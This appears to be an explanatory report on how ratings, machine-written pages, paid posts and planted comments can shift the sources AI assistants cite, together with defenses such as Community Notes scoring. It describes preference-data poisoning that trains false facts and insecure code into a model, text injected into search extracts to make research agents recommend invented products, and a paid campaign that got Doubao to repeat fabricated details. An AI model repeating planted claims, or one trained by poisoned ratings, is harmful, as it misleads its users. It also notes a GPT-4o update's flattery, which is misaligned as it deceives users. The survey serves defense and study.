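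In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) simulated what happens as machine-written articles accumulate. For each of 1,000 questions, they collected ten web pages through Google. A small version of GPT-5 then combined some of these pages into new articles written to rank well in search, and the researchers added one per round for 20 rounds. The table shows the results when a language model ranked the pages.

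| Machine-written share of all pages | Share of the top ten results | Share of the pages cited | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

The machine-written pages were overrepresented in the top results, but the answers didn't become less accurate. With BM25, the older keyword-matching formula, the pages spread in much the same way and accuracy fell by only half a percentage point. One reason is that the new pages were better by the researchers' measure, in which a larger model judged 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the original pages.

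The researchers call this "retrieval collapse," though in this test the loss was in variety. The new articles added little to the original ten pages, so eight that agreed would give an assistant much less independent evidence than they appeared to. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could make models favor a weaker source, so an error that appeared in several of these articles might be hard to correct.

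Accuracy might also fall if the machine-written pages were worse. In a separate test with pages that contained deliberate errors, the language-model ranker kept almost all of those pages out of the top ten. BM25 ranked some of them in the top ten, and the share of correct answers fell from 68% to 66%.

### When an assistant reads its own answers

A loop can also form without ratings. For example, someone asks an assistant for the best headphones and publishes an article based on the answer, and the assistant later finds that article. Druck and Smith (2026) simulated this process in *RAG Collapse*. They work for Graphite, a firm with a tool that tracks how AI systems answer particular questions.

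In the researchers' most realistic simulation, the model started with a pool of pages that ChatGPT had cited. In each of up to 30 rounds, the model answered a question ten times and turned one answer into an article. The researchers added the article to the pool, and a search tool picked the most relevant extracts for the next round. For questions that compare things such as products or restaurants, they counted the answers as collapsed when all ten named exactly the same items.

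When GPT-5.2 was tested on 742 such questions, the share with collapsed answers rose from 7% at the start to 74% at the end. Answers from versions of Claude and Gemini also collapsed in a simpler simulation. The collapse didn't happen when the researchers added no articles based on the model's answers.

The results depended heavily on luck. For a question about the best streamers on Twitch, a live video site, one streamer went from appearing in half of the answers to all of them, while another frequent pick disappeared. When the researchers ran the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time, much as different songs succeeded in different worlds. Even items that had appeared in every answer at the start dropped out about 7% to 10% of the time.

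The models were also more likely to cite articles based on their own answers. In one set of tests, they cited 39% of these articles, compared with 9% of other machine-written pages and 7% of human-written ones. The articles often answered the question more directly, but that didn't explain the whole gap. Among pages with top marks for directness, organization and relevance, the models cited 38% of the articles based on their own answers and 13% of the others.

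This is strong evidence that such a loop can lock in particular answers, at least when nothing else enters the pool. On the real web, people keep publishing new articles, and search engines may filter out near-duplicates. The simulation also measured agreement, not accuracy, so ten identical answers could all be right. Druck and Smith excluded questions with a single correct answer because agreement on those is desirable.

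### Has anyone measured a decline?

No published study appears to have tracked the accuracy of a deployed assistant's sources over time. In the closest study, Druck and Smith collected the pages that ChatGPT cited for the same questions in January and June 2026. They used GPTZero, which estimates whether a language model wrote a text, and counted the pages it labeled fully or partly machine-written.

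| Type of question | January 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 38.9% | 42.7% |
| Comparisons of products, places and so on | 41.1% | 45.8% |
| Other questions, such as requests for advice | 20.6% | 27.5% |

The increases in machine-written pages are larger than chance would explain, but they don't show whether the pages were accurate. In the simulation by Yu and colleagues, machine-written pages were correct more often than the originals. Detection tools also make mistakes, and their error rates may change as writing styles and language models change.

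Even a proven fall in accuracy wouldn't show that user feedback caused it. ChatGPT may cite more machine-written pages because there are more of them on the web, because its search system favors them, or because OpenAI changed something else between January and June. The comparison can't separate these causes, and it doesn't include a version of ChatGPT that ignored ratings and clicks.

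## Can fake ratings or paid posts change an assistant's answers?

Paid posts can change an assistant's answers, at least on subjects that few other pages cover. In 2026 researchers published articles about a concept they had invented, and eight of ten AI search services cited the articles within a week. The researchers also paid a marketing company $14 to publish posts about something else they had made up, and one service repeated the false details within an hour of publication.

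The evidence on fake ratings is weaker. Fake ratings have changed small language models in the laboratory, but no published experiment appears to have used them to change which sources a commercial assistant cites. No one seems to have measured how fake upvotes on forum posts affect AI answers either, although Reddit removes large numbers of fake upvotes.

### Fake profiles and fake clicks

People were cheating rating systems long before AI assistants existed. Online shops and film sites often recommend items based on other users' ratings, which gives sellers a reason to create fake profiles, a practice researchers call shilling. If a book has 20 ratings with an average of 3.5 stars, ten fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4.0. Some recommenders look for users with similar tastes instead of taking an average. A fake profile can manipulate these systems by also rating well-known books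 the way most readers do. The profile then resembles many real users, and the system recommends the promoted book to them.

Click fraud is best known from advertising. Advertisers often pay for each click, so a company can raise a rival's costs by clicking on the rival's ads. The owner of a website that displays ads can also click on them to earn more.

People can also use fake clicks to manipulate ordinary search results if the search engine learns from clicks, as Google's does. The standard correction for position bias could reduce the number of fake clicks they need. In the earlier example, each click on page B counted as five, so 100 clicks in 1,000 showings gave it a corrected rate of 0.50. Fake clicks in another 50 of those showings would have raised that rate to 0.75. A search engine therefore has to remove fake clicks before it corrects the rest.

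An assistant that kept an approval rate for each source would have a similar weakness. Suppose the accurate source and the error-prone one from the earlier example each have 1,000 honest ratings. If users notice every error, the error-prone source needs 834 fake thumbs-ups to overtake the accurate one. If users notice only one error in ten, it needs 99, because the two sources' honest ratings are nearly the same. Errors that users miss also make a rating system easier to cheat.

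### Training a model on dishonest ratings

Users can rate only what the language model writes, which is an obstacle for someone who wants to influence the model itself. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested a way around this in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025). The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then presses thumbs-up if it gives the false one. The model writes the false statement only because the attacker asked for it, but the company's records then show that a user liked it.

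The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, and trained it with KTO, the method that learns from single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In the standard test, the simulated attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the rest came from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. One of the false claims was that an invented creature called a "wag" lives in African jungles.

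After training, the model had to choose between a false statement and a true one. It also answered open questions, such as what a wag is, and another language model checked those answers for the false claims.

| What the dishonest ratings rewarded | False or unsafe choice before the attack | False or unsafe choice after the attack | Open questions after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | Original answers returned |
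| False financial news | 34% | 81% | Original answers returned |
| Code that skips a security check | Not reported | 53% | 60% unsafe |

The 65% figure comes from a version in which the attacker's request also included the question that later users would ask. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed about the same, so a company that relied on such tests wouldn't notice the change.

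For the false news, the number of dishonest ratings mattered more than their share of the training data. One hundred dishonest ratings were enough to produce a statistically significant effect. The model still chose the false headline 73% of the time when the training data had 100 ordinary examples for every dishonest one. Hillel and colleagues suggest this is because the dishonest ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and do little to counteract them.

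The attack looks stronger than it was because the model had only two options. A model that guesses will pick the false statement half the time, so 51% means the model went from usually rejecting the claim to guessing, and 65% is a mild preference for the false statement.

The false claims were much less successful with open questions, the kind people ask assistants. In tests with up to 5,000 examples, the model went back to its original answers even when 40% of the examples were dishonest. When the researchers used 10,000 examples, half of them dishonest, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The team's poster for *LLM Hypnosis* gives lower rates for open questions with large numbers of examples: 11% for invented animals and 8% for false news.

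The attack was also much weaker with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The effect was 11% on the two-way choices and 5% on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the KTO results, but the numbers don't support that.

Preference training can teach a model false facts if an attacker can add to the training data directly. When the researchers added false claims as liked answers to plain questions, the model chose them 97% of the time and repeated them in 93% of its open answers. Ordinary users can't do this. They have to use an artificial request to get the model to make the false statement, and the model seems to partly learn to associate such statements with such requests.

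It is hard to say what the same attack would do to a commercial assistant. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5 and tested it only on the first step, where it gave the false statement 43% of the time when asked to choose at random. They also didn't test reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which is how OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update. A reward for correctness could discourage the model from repeating a false claim that users appeared to like.

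Scale could also protect a large company. If the company trained on a random 1% of its ratings, an attacker would need to submit about 10,000 ratings to get 100 into the training data. Those 100 might be mixed with a million honest ones, a much smaller share of fake ratings than the study tested.

None of the experiments involved sources, but the insecure code result suggests that a preference for a source could be easier to plant than a false fact. The model could already write the code with or without the security check, and the ratings only changed which version it tended to write. Hillel and colleagues think this is easier than making a model accept something that contradicts what it learned earlier. An assistant that already cites both health agencies and forums similarly chooses which to cite each time it answers a question about ashwagandha.

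Song and colleagues created such a preference by putting one invented shop's name on the better product in 80% of the relevant pairs. An attacker would struggle to create a similar imbalance for Wikipedia, which appears in many honest ratings, but would find it easier for an obscure website that appears in very few.

### Adding a sentence to a page that assistants keep finding

Posting on a website is more direct, because it can affect an answer without any training. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied whether assistants that run many searches and then write a long report with citations keep returning to pages that anyone can add to.

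The study used 176 questions in 11 groups. Each group covered one subject, such as where to have brunch in Detroit or how to cancel an internet contract, and its questions approached that subject in different ways. The researchers chose subjects that people often consult forums about and where manipulation could be profitable or harmful, so the results don't represent all questions.

Three research systems with public code, called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, answered the questions. Between 17% and 23% of the pages they retrieved came from sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. More than half of those pages came from Reddit. The systems also retrieved some pages repeatedly. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. A single comment on a page like that could reach people who had asked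 different questions.

The researchers used software to intercept the search results and add about 13 words to the short extract from one page, without posting anything on the web. The added words recommended an invented restaurant, dating app or other product. If the search didn't return the page, the system never received the added text. The researchers then counted how often a system received the altered extract, how often its report cited the page, and how often the report named the invented product.

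| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the added text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| **Share of all reports** | | | |
| Cited the altered page | 60.6% | 55.2% | 34.4% |
| Named the invented product | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |
| **Share of reports whose system received the text** | | | |
| Cited the altered page | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Named the invented product | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |

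The overall rate for naming the product is the product of two numbers:

P(named) = P(received) × P(named, if received)

The study's abstract describes 38% to 51% as the share of reports that cited the added text. But in the results table, that range is the share that named the invented product when the system had received the text. Across all reports, 22% to 37% named the product. Co-STORM, for example, received the text for 60.6% of its reports and named the product in 50.6% of those, or 30.7% of all its reports.

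The table also shows how much a citation count can exaggerate influence. Co-STORM cited the altered page in every report for which the search returned it, but named the product in only half of those reports.

Altering three pages instead of one raised the share of all reports that named the product to 33% to 46%. In another test, the systems received whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The added text made up less than 4% of everything they retrieved, but 18% to 31% of all reports named the product.

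When the systems received a recommendation for a made-up roadside assistance company, they named it in 45% to 100% of their reports, compared with 0% to 30% for a made-up cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a new local business sounds believable, while the model is more likely to reject an unknown currency.

The original questions included two groups about supplements, one for building muscle and one for losing weight. The attack had almost no chance to work on these because the searches rarely returned the same user-written pages twice. The researchers later tested 460 questions based on Reddit posts about supplements and similar substances, mostly ones with little reliable evidence behind them. This time the added text recommended a compound that doesn't exist. Co-STORM received the text for 21.5% of the questions and named the compound in 10% of all its reports, or 46.5%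 of those for which it had received the text. Judging by these results, an answer about an obscure peptide is probably easier to manipulate than one about ashwagandha, which health agencies have written about.

These rates could overstate what a real attacker would achieve. All three systems used GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by 2026. The researchers chose which pages to alter by looking at the systems' search records, which an outsider wouldn't have. In the main test, they put the added words straight into the search extract, but a real search engine decides which part of a page to show and might leave out a new comment. Moderators could also delete the comment before a search engine found it.

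The full-thread test made the attack harder in one way, because the researchers always put the attacker's text at the end. They point out that fake upvotes could move a comment higher, where some systems would be more likely to read it, but they didn't test this.

The Cornell Tech team couldn't intercept searches by commercial products, but it collected the citations two of them gave for the same 176 questions. User-generated content made up 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1%) and 3 of the 748 from OpenAI's equivalent (0.4%). Gemini also cited some pages repeatedly, including one YouTube video about canceling an internet contract that it cited in answers to 19 questions.

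OpenAI's system may therefore be much harder to influence through forum posts. However, it cited only about four pages per report, compared with Gemini's 29, and it could have read Reddit threads without citing them.

The result also applies only to one research model, which the team reached through OpenAI's developer interface, not to ChatGPT in general. In a separate set of citations that Liu and colleagues collected, Wikipedia was ChatGPT's most cited website, with 3.2% of the total. The Cornell Tech study counts Wikipedia as user-generated content, so Wikipedia alone had a larger share in ChatGPT than all user-generated sites combined had in OpenAI's research model.

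### Can a filter catch the added text?

The Cornell Tech team tried three kinds of defense. The simplest was to block eight large sites with user-generated content. This stops the attack through posts on those sites, but not through posts elsewhere. Co-STORM didn't replace the blocked pages, so the average number of pages it retrieved per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2. A language model that graded the reports gave them 4.26 out of 5 on average, down from 4.30.

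Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes reports worse, although they measured only a tiny loss. They argue that the grades mostly reflect how well a report is written and wouldn't show the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, but they didn't ask readers which reports were more useful.

The second approach was to look for suspicious wording. Some earlier attacks on retrieval systems used strings of odd words, which a filter can spot because they are hard for a language model to predict, but the Cornell Tech team's recommendations were fluent sentences. Three detectors scored between 0.62 and 0.68 at telling altered extracts from ordinary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The altered extracts were also more predictable than what real users had written, so a filter that removed odd-looking text would have removed the genuine comments first.

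A language model could instead read each extract and judge whether it looks like a disguised advertisement. Checking only user-generated content would increase the number of language model calls a system makes by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. The researchers didn't measure how many altered extracts such a check would catch, and they expect that it would sometimes remove honest comments that mention a product.

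The third approach was to compare finished reports. Reports that named an invented product were very similar to clean reports on the same question, with similarity scores of 0.86 to 0.89. Clean reports on different questions from the same group scored only 0.72 to 0.80 when compared with each other. The researchers take this as evidence that a filter on finished reports wouldn't work. But reports on different questions would naturally differ more, so a fairer baseline would be two clean reports on the same question. Still, an added sentence changes very little of a long report, so a measure of overall similarity is unlikely to find it.

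Models can resist cruder attempts. *The Injection Paradox* tested prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document for a language model to follow. Without an injection, Claude Opus 4.6 placed the target brand in its top two recommendations 54% of the time. When one of the brand's four documents contained an injection, the model didn't place the brand in its top two in any of 50 trials. The other three documents were unchanged but no longer helped the brand.

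This is reassuring about hidden instructions, but it doesn't help with a post that only praises a product, because there is no instruction to detect. It could also create a new problem, since a competitor might try to plant a bad document if one is enough to ruin a brand's chances.

### Publishing on the live web

Zhang and colleagues thought it would be unethical to put false information in front of real people, so they didn't post their inventions online. Liu and colleagues, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, did publish on real websites, but they avoided subjects such as health, money and politics, and deleted their own posts afterwards.

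The researchers first checked which websites AI search services cite. In March 2026 they put 120 questions to ten services, including ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and the Chinese services Doubao, DeepSeek and Wenxin. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 websites. The 20 most cited sites received 20.5% of DeepSeek's citations and 70.8% of Wenxin's.

Some services also favored sites owned by their parent company. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu sites, 13.7 times the share those sites received from the other services. Doubao showed a similar preference for sites owned by its parent company, ByteDance.

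The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing sites linked to frequently cited sources. On 15 of the sites, the barriers to both steps were low or medium. So someone who wants to appear in an AI answer can often find a site the assistant already cites that accepts posts from strangers.

In April the team published 27 articles, three on each of nine sites. One article on each site described an invented method for controlling fuel in low gravity, another described an invented keyboard, and a third argued that AI would replace junior programmers. Every article contained made-up names or figures that none of the services had produced beforehand, so if one later appeared in an answer, the team could trace it to their articles.

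The table gives the results for the first week. The percentages cover only the services that cited an article, starting from the day each service first cited one.

| Subject | Services that cited an article | Answers that cited an article | Answers with made-up details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fuel method | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Programmers' jobs | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

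Across all services and all seven days, 17.5% of the answers cited an article and 7.5% contained a made-up detail.

The fuel method was an easy case because no other pages described it, so an assistant that searched for it had little to cite besides those few articles. Citing them could be reasonable if the answer warned that no other source seemed to describe the method. Liu and colleagues counted whether the details appeared, not whether the answer endorsed them. The articles had much less effect on answers about programmers' jobs. Plenty of pages already discussed that question, which makes it closer to what people usually ask.

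Services also differed in how often they repeated made-up details from the articles they cited. After Doubao first cited an article on the fuel method, 86% of its answers cited one and 66% repeated a made-up detail. For ChatGPT, the figures were 35% and 10%. Perplexity cited the articles in 37% of its answers but never repeated the details.

To check that the result didn't depend on one strange topic, the team invented ten more, including a toy, a theme park, a television show and a late-night soy milk stall. They published three posts on each and queried all ten services every day for a week. For nine of the ten topics, at least one service cited a post or repeated its details. The exception was a scented storage box, apparently because the services misread its name and searched for something else. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% contained a made-up detail. DeepSeek didn't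 cite any of the posts.

The replication is good evidence that the effect extends beyond one invented concept. But all ten topics were invented, so the replication doesn't show that a few posts could change an answer on a subject that many reliable pages already cover.

The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. The researchers wrote five pairs of articles about little-known travel destinations, and put one article from each pair on a site that AI services often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. In every pair, the article on the frequently cited site appeared in an answer first. The researchers then added more posts to the rarely cited sites. The most successful of these sites needed 20 posts before any service cited one, and a self-hosted blog still had no citations a week after its 40th post.

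More posts on a frequently cited site came with more citations, but with diminishing returns. One article produced 24 citations, while 20 articles produced 128, about five times as many. Each article count was tested with a different invented product, so some of the difference may come from the products themselves.

Removing a post doesn't immediately undo its effect. Liu and colleagues deleted the original 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the fuel method four days later, probably because it or its search provider had kept a copy.

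### What $14 can buy

Companies already sell this service under the name generative engine optimization, or GEO. Liu and colleagues found 13 providers, with advertised starting prices from $280 a year to $2,500 a month. The providers' claims about their results are advertising, so the team bought a small package to test its effect.

In one test, researchers invented a medical imaging technique and paid a Chinese provider $14 to promote it. Within 28 minutes of the payment, the provider had published 13 posts on five websites. An hour later, the AI assistant Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated some of the made-up details. Those details hadn't appeared in any service's answers before the purchase.

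The accounts that published the posts weren't new and had previously posted about a range of unrelated commercial subjects. A website could look for paid campaigns by checking for that pattern and for near-identical posts that appear within minutes of each other. Neither sign proves that anyone paid for a particular post.

The purchase shows that payment can lead to a citation in a real product. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the team bought one package about one invented subject and confirmed a citation in one service. The price is also for a subject with no competition, whereas a company that wanted an assistant to recommend its mattress would have to compete with many existing reviews and with other companies doing the same thing.

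The controlled experiments didn't use fake votes or bought engagement either. They show that publishing in the right place can be enough by itself to change an assistant's answers, but not how much votes would add.

### Fake votes on Reddit

Companies are already trying to influence AI answers through Reddit, according to the moderators of r/Biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental treatments. In late May 2026 they announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) quotes their explanation that "companies are using us for AEO", or answer engine optimization, another name for GEO. The moderators also blamed a surge of interest in peptides and the growing use of AI to write posts.

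Moderators see suspicious posts that ordinary readers may never notice, so their statement is good evidence that companies are trying. It doesn't show that ChatGPT or Google repeated the companies' claims. The Cornell Tech supplement test makes it plausible that they did, but it used simulated search results.

The ban also keeps out people with honest questions or experiences, and assistants that search the forum will find fewer new posts about peptides.

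Fake upvotes could help a company's account gain permission to post on Reddit. Reddit was one of the harder sites for new accounts in Liu and colleagues' tests, partly because of its rules about karma, a score that users earn mainly when others upvote their posts. Fake upvotes could also move a post up the page. They could attract more upvotes, as planted votes did in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment, or sway a model that reads the vote count, as in Chupilkin's experiment.

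Each of these steps is plausible, but no published experiment appears to have tested the whole sequence from a fake vote to an assistant's answer. A vote might also make no difference. If an assistant's search returns a thread because its title closely matches the question, the assistant may read a comment in it whether that comment has two upvotes or 200.

Reddit has its own reasons to fight posts that brands disguise as ordinary conversation to get chatbots to mention them. Such posts could make its forums less valuable to AI companies as well as to readers. OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, have deals to use Reddit's content, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story that also describes Reddit's campaign against the posts.

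Reddit's AI tools have reduced users' exposure to spam by 20% and remove nearly 2 million fake votes a day, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026). These figures cover the whole site, and many of the fake votes probably have nothing to do with AI search. They show that cheating is common and that Reddit catches a lot of it, but not how many fake votes remain.

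## Which safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Companies can guard against misleading ratings when they collect ratings, combine them and rank sources. The best-studied safeguard comes from Community Notes on the social network X, which gives a comment a high score only if people who usually disagree approve of it. This reduces the influence of one-sided majorities but leaves many helpful comments unpublished. No published study appears to have tested whether any of the safeguards below makes a commercial assistant's sources more accurate.

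### Why not ignore ratings?

A company could stop using ratings and clicks. Fake ratings on its own product would then have no effect, but the company would lose one of its best ways to find mistakes. Users ask about things that developers didn't think to test, and some users know the subject well. A pharmacist might notice that an assistant keeps citing an outdated page about ashwagandha and a thyroid drug. Even if only one user in ten notices the mistake and one in ten of those reports it, 1,000 answers containing the mistake would produce about ten complaints.

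The GPT-4o update is evidence for both sides of this argument. OpenAI's laboratory tests did not detect the model's flattery, but neither did users' ratings, which had probably made it worse.

A safer approach would be to have a person check a source when users complain about it, without letting complaints change its rank automatically. A false complaint would then waste a reviewer's time but wouldn't affect anyone's answer. The company has to pay for the reviewers, and it still won't hear about errors that no user notices.

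### Asking about sources separately

An assistant could ask users separately whether the answer was helpful and whether its sources were accurate. A friendly tone should then affect the source rating less.

People can judge sources fairly well when researchers ask about trust directly. In *How Fake News Affect Trust in the Output of a Machine Learning* (2020), participants each rated 20 stories from quality newspapers, tabloids and fake news sites. Their ranking of the 13 sources broadly matched that of nine media researchers. But telling a newspaper of record from a fake news blog is easier than choosing between two plausible health sites. Experts can also trust or dismiss an article because of the publication's reputation, as journalists sometimes did in *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020).

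Most users of an assistant couldn't answer the question about accuracy, because they haven't opened the sources. The company could ask only those who have. At the 1% click rate Pew measured for Google's AI summaries, that would be about 10,000 people for every million answers. They might not be typical, since some people open a source because they already doubt the answer.

### Limiting accounts and detecting groups

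Community Notes has several years of experience with organized raters. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts on X, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays those that score well enough. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a collaboration between Stanford University and X's own team, describe several defenses:

- Each account needs a phone number from a trusted carrier, which costs roughly $3 a month.
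- X recalculates each note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the score falls too low, the note has to collect more ratings.
- X looks for accounts with unusually similar rating patterns. It can drop their ratings or check how much a note's score depends on them.
- X calculates a separate score from ratings that it requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the one based on all ratings, the note stays hidden.

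X added the check on requested ratings because Selvam and colleagues had found that a small coordinated group could fake agreement among people with different views. In simulations with real data, fewer than ten added ratings could push up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold for display. The researchers estimated that this would cost about $30 per note if no other defense interfered.

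Asking users to rate particular answers could suit an AI assistant, because an attacker can't choose which answers to rate. If only a random 1% of users could rate a given item, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts to cast the same number of votes. That figure is a calculation and doesn't measure how many attacks the check has stopped on X.

Each defense has a drawback for honest users. Stricter phone checks would exclude some of them, and waiting for more ratings delays useful notes. Searching for similar raters could flag people who just share an interest.

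### How Community Notes rewards agreement

The algorithm gives a rating of "helpful" the value 1, "somewhat helpful" 0.5 and "not helpful" 0. It then predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how generous rater *u* is.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.
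- *i*ₙ is the note's score, which reflects the approval that the other terms can't explain.

The algorithm has no direct information about raters' beliefs. It calculates the numbers that best predict all past ratings, so people who have rated notes alike end up on the same side. X generally displays a note only if it scores at least 0.40.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes about ashwagandha. Based on their past ratings, the algorithm has assigned *f*ᵤ = 1 to 80 supplement enthusiasts and *f*ᵤ = −1 to 20 skeptics. Let μ = 0.2 and *i*ᵤ = 0 for every rater.

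| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts who find it helpful | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Skeptics who find it helpful | 0 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Overall approval | 80% | 70% |
| Note's viewpoint, *f*ₙ | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Note's score, *i*ₙ | 0.30 | 0.425 |
| High enough to display? | No | Yes |

For Note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for enthusiasts and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for skeptics, which matches how they voted. Note A has more supporters, but the viewpoint term explains much of their approval. Note B wins because its support is spread more evenly.

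The example leaves out a penalty on large values. As *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains, the penalty pulls notes with few ratings more strongly toward zero. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) gives a simplified version:

*i*ₙ = (sum of adjusted ratings) / (number of ratings + λ)

An adjusted rating is the rating minus the other terms in the prediction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If every adjusted rating is 0.5 and λ is 5, a note with five ratings scores 0.25. It needs 20 ratings to reach 0.40.

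### Does the formula select better notes?

In X's original survey-based test, reported in *Birdwatch* (2022), the formula was better than a method that ignored viewpoints at selecting notes that people of different political affiliations found helpful. Later evaluations are more mixed.

X replaced a simple majority rule with the formula at the end of February 2022. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. The contributors became less polarized, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Fewer notes also received a decision under the formula than under the majority rule. Ten independent evaluators scored a sample of 160 notes and rated the later ones higher on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

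The formula needs many ratings to work well. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's public code on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater rated every note, the formula published all but 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic number of ratings per note, it failed to publish more than 40% of them in every condition. X also has a filter that removes raters who often disagree with the final decisions. Once about 12% of the simulated raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the filter stopped working and no helpful notes were published.

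These rates depend on how the researchers simulated the raters. But Truong and colleagues also cite figures from X itself. Between January 2021 and January 2025, only 8.3% of notes there reached "helpful" status, after an average delay of 26 hours, though many of the others probably didn't deserve that status.

Judging raters by whether they agree with the final decision can also change how they vote. X began doing this in September 2022, and new contributors have to earn enough points for agreement before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of raters on the majority side then rose from 58.4% to 63.1%. Those still in the minority moved closer to the center, and controversial topics attracted relatively less participation. Other changes on X could have contributed, but the results suggest that some people had started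 to predict the majority's view instead of giving their own, so a fall in measured polarization isn't always a sign of real agreement.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings the formula can predict consistently, even if they usually disagree with the majority. Their method was better at predicting ratings it hadn't seen, but they didn't test whether it selected more accurate notes.

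### Could it score an assistant's sources?

An assistant could use the same formula to score websites instead of notes. A forum that only supplement enthusiasts liked would score lower than a site that both enthusiasts and skeptics found useful. Delay would be less of a problem than on X, because the assistant could calculate the scores before anyone asked a question.

Some evidence suggests that Community Notes already responds to the quality of sources. In *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (2025), raters found notes less helpful if they cited politically biased sources, by 3.8% for left-leaning sources and 1.5% for right-leaning ones. *Who Checks the Checkers?* (2024) found that the algorithm tended to mark down notes with lower-quality sources. But these raters were judging short notes meant to correct a claim, so they had more reason to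 look at the evidence than someone rating a chatbot's answer.

The formula can correct for a rater's generosity and viewpoint, but not for an error that everyone misses. On X, the scale of viewpoints mostly reflects politics, and people on the left and right could easily both wrongly believe that ashwagandha is harmless. In the earlier example where users noticed one error in ten, approval of the accurate and error-prone sources differed by only two percentage points. If that gap were the same among people of all viewpoints, the formula would give the two sources nearly equal scores.

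The penalty on items with few ratings would also put specialist websites at a disadvantage. And the company would have to keep a record of how each user rated past answers, which could reveal that user's health problems or political views.

### Showing sources that have few ratings

A source can't get ratings if it never appears, so an assistant can reserve a small share of its answers for sources with few ratings. Engineers call this exploration. It prevents an early thumbs-down from excluding a good source forever. If the assistant picks these sources at random, it also collects data for correcting position bias in clicks.

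Some users will get worse answers as a result. Suppose the assistant usually cites a source that is wrong in 5% of answers, and the company tests another without knowing that it is wrong in 30%. Each 100 test answers will contain about 25 more errors than usual. The table combines this figure with the earlier estimates of how many ratings the company needs to tell the two sources apart.

| Share of errors users notice | Ratings needed for the new source | Extra wrong answers among those rated |
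|---|---|---|
| 100% | about 84 | 21 |
| 50% | about 305 | 76 |
| 10% | about 6,600 | 1,650 |

If only one user in 50 leaves a rating, the last figure becomes 82,500. Exploration therefore has a much smaller downside when users notice errors than when they don't.

A company can limit the cost by testing a source less as the evidence accumulates. One standard method ranks sources by an optimistic estimate of their approval:

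score = approval rate + √(2 ln *N* / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of ratings for the source and *N* is the total for all sources. A source with 80% approval from 900 ratings scores about 0.92. A new source with 60% approval from ten ratings scores about 1.77, so the assistant tries it again. If its approval stays at 60%, its score drops below the first source's after about 130 ratings. This method needs fewer test answers, but it still relies on approval being a good guide to accuracy.

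For medical questions, the company could have experts check a new source before any user sees it. It could also show an extra link to the source below the answer without letting the model use the source, but few people would open the link.

### Checking for a hidden interest

An assistant can also examine pages before the model reads them, without using ratings at all. Zhou, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, propose a check for pages whose publishers have a stake in the answer. A person or program gives each page four ratings from 0 to 1, and the page's score is:

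*S* = (*I* × *A* × *O* × *P*)^(1/4)

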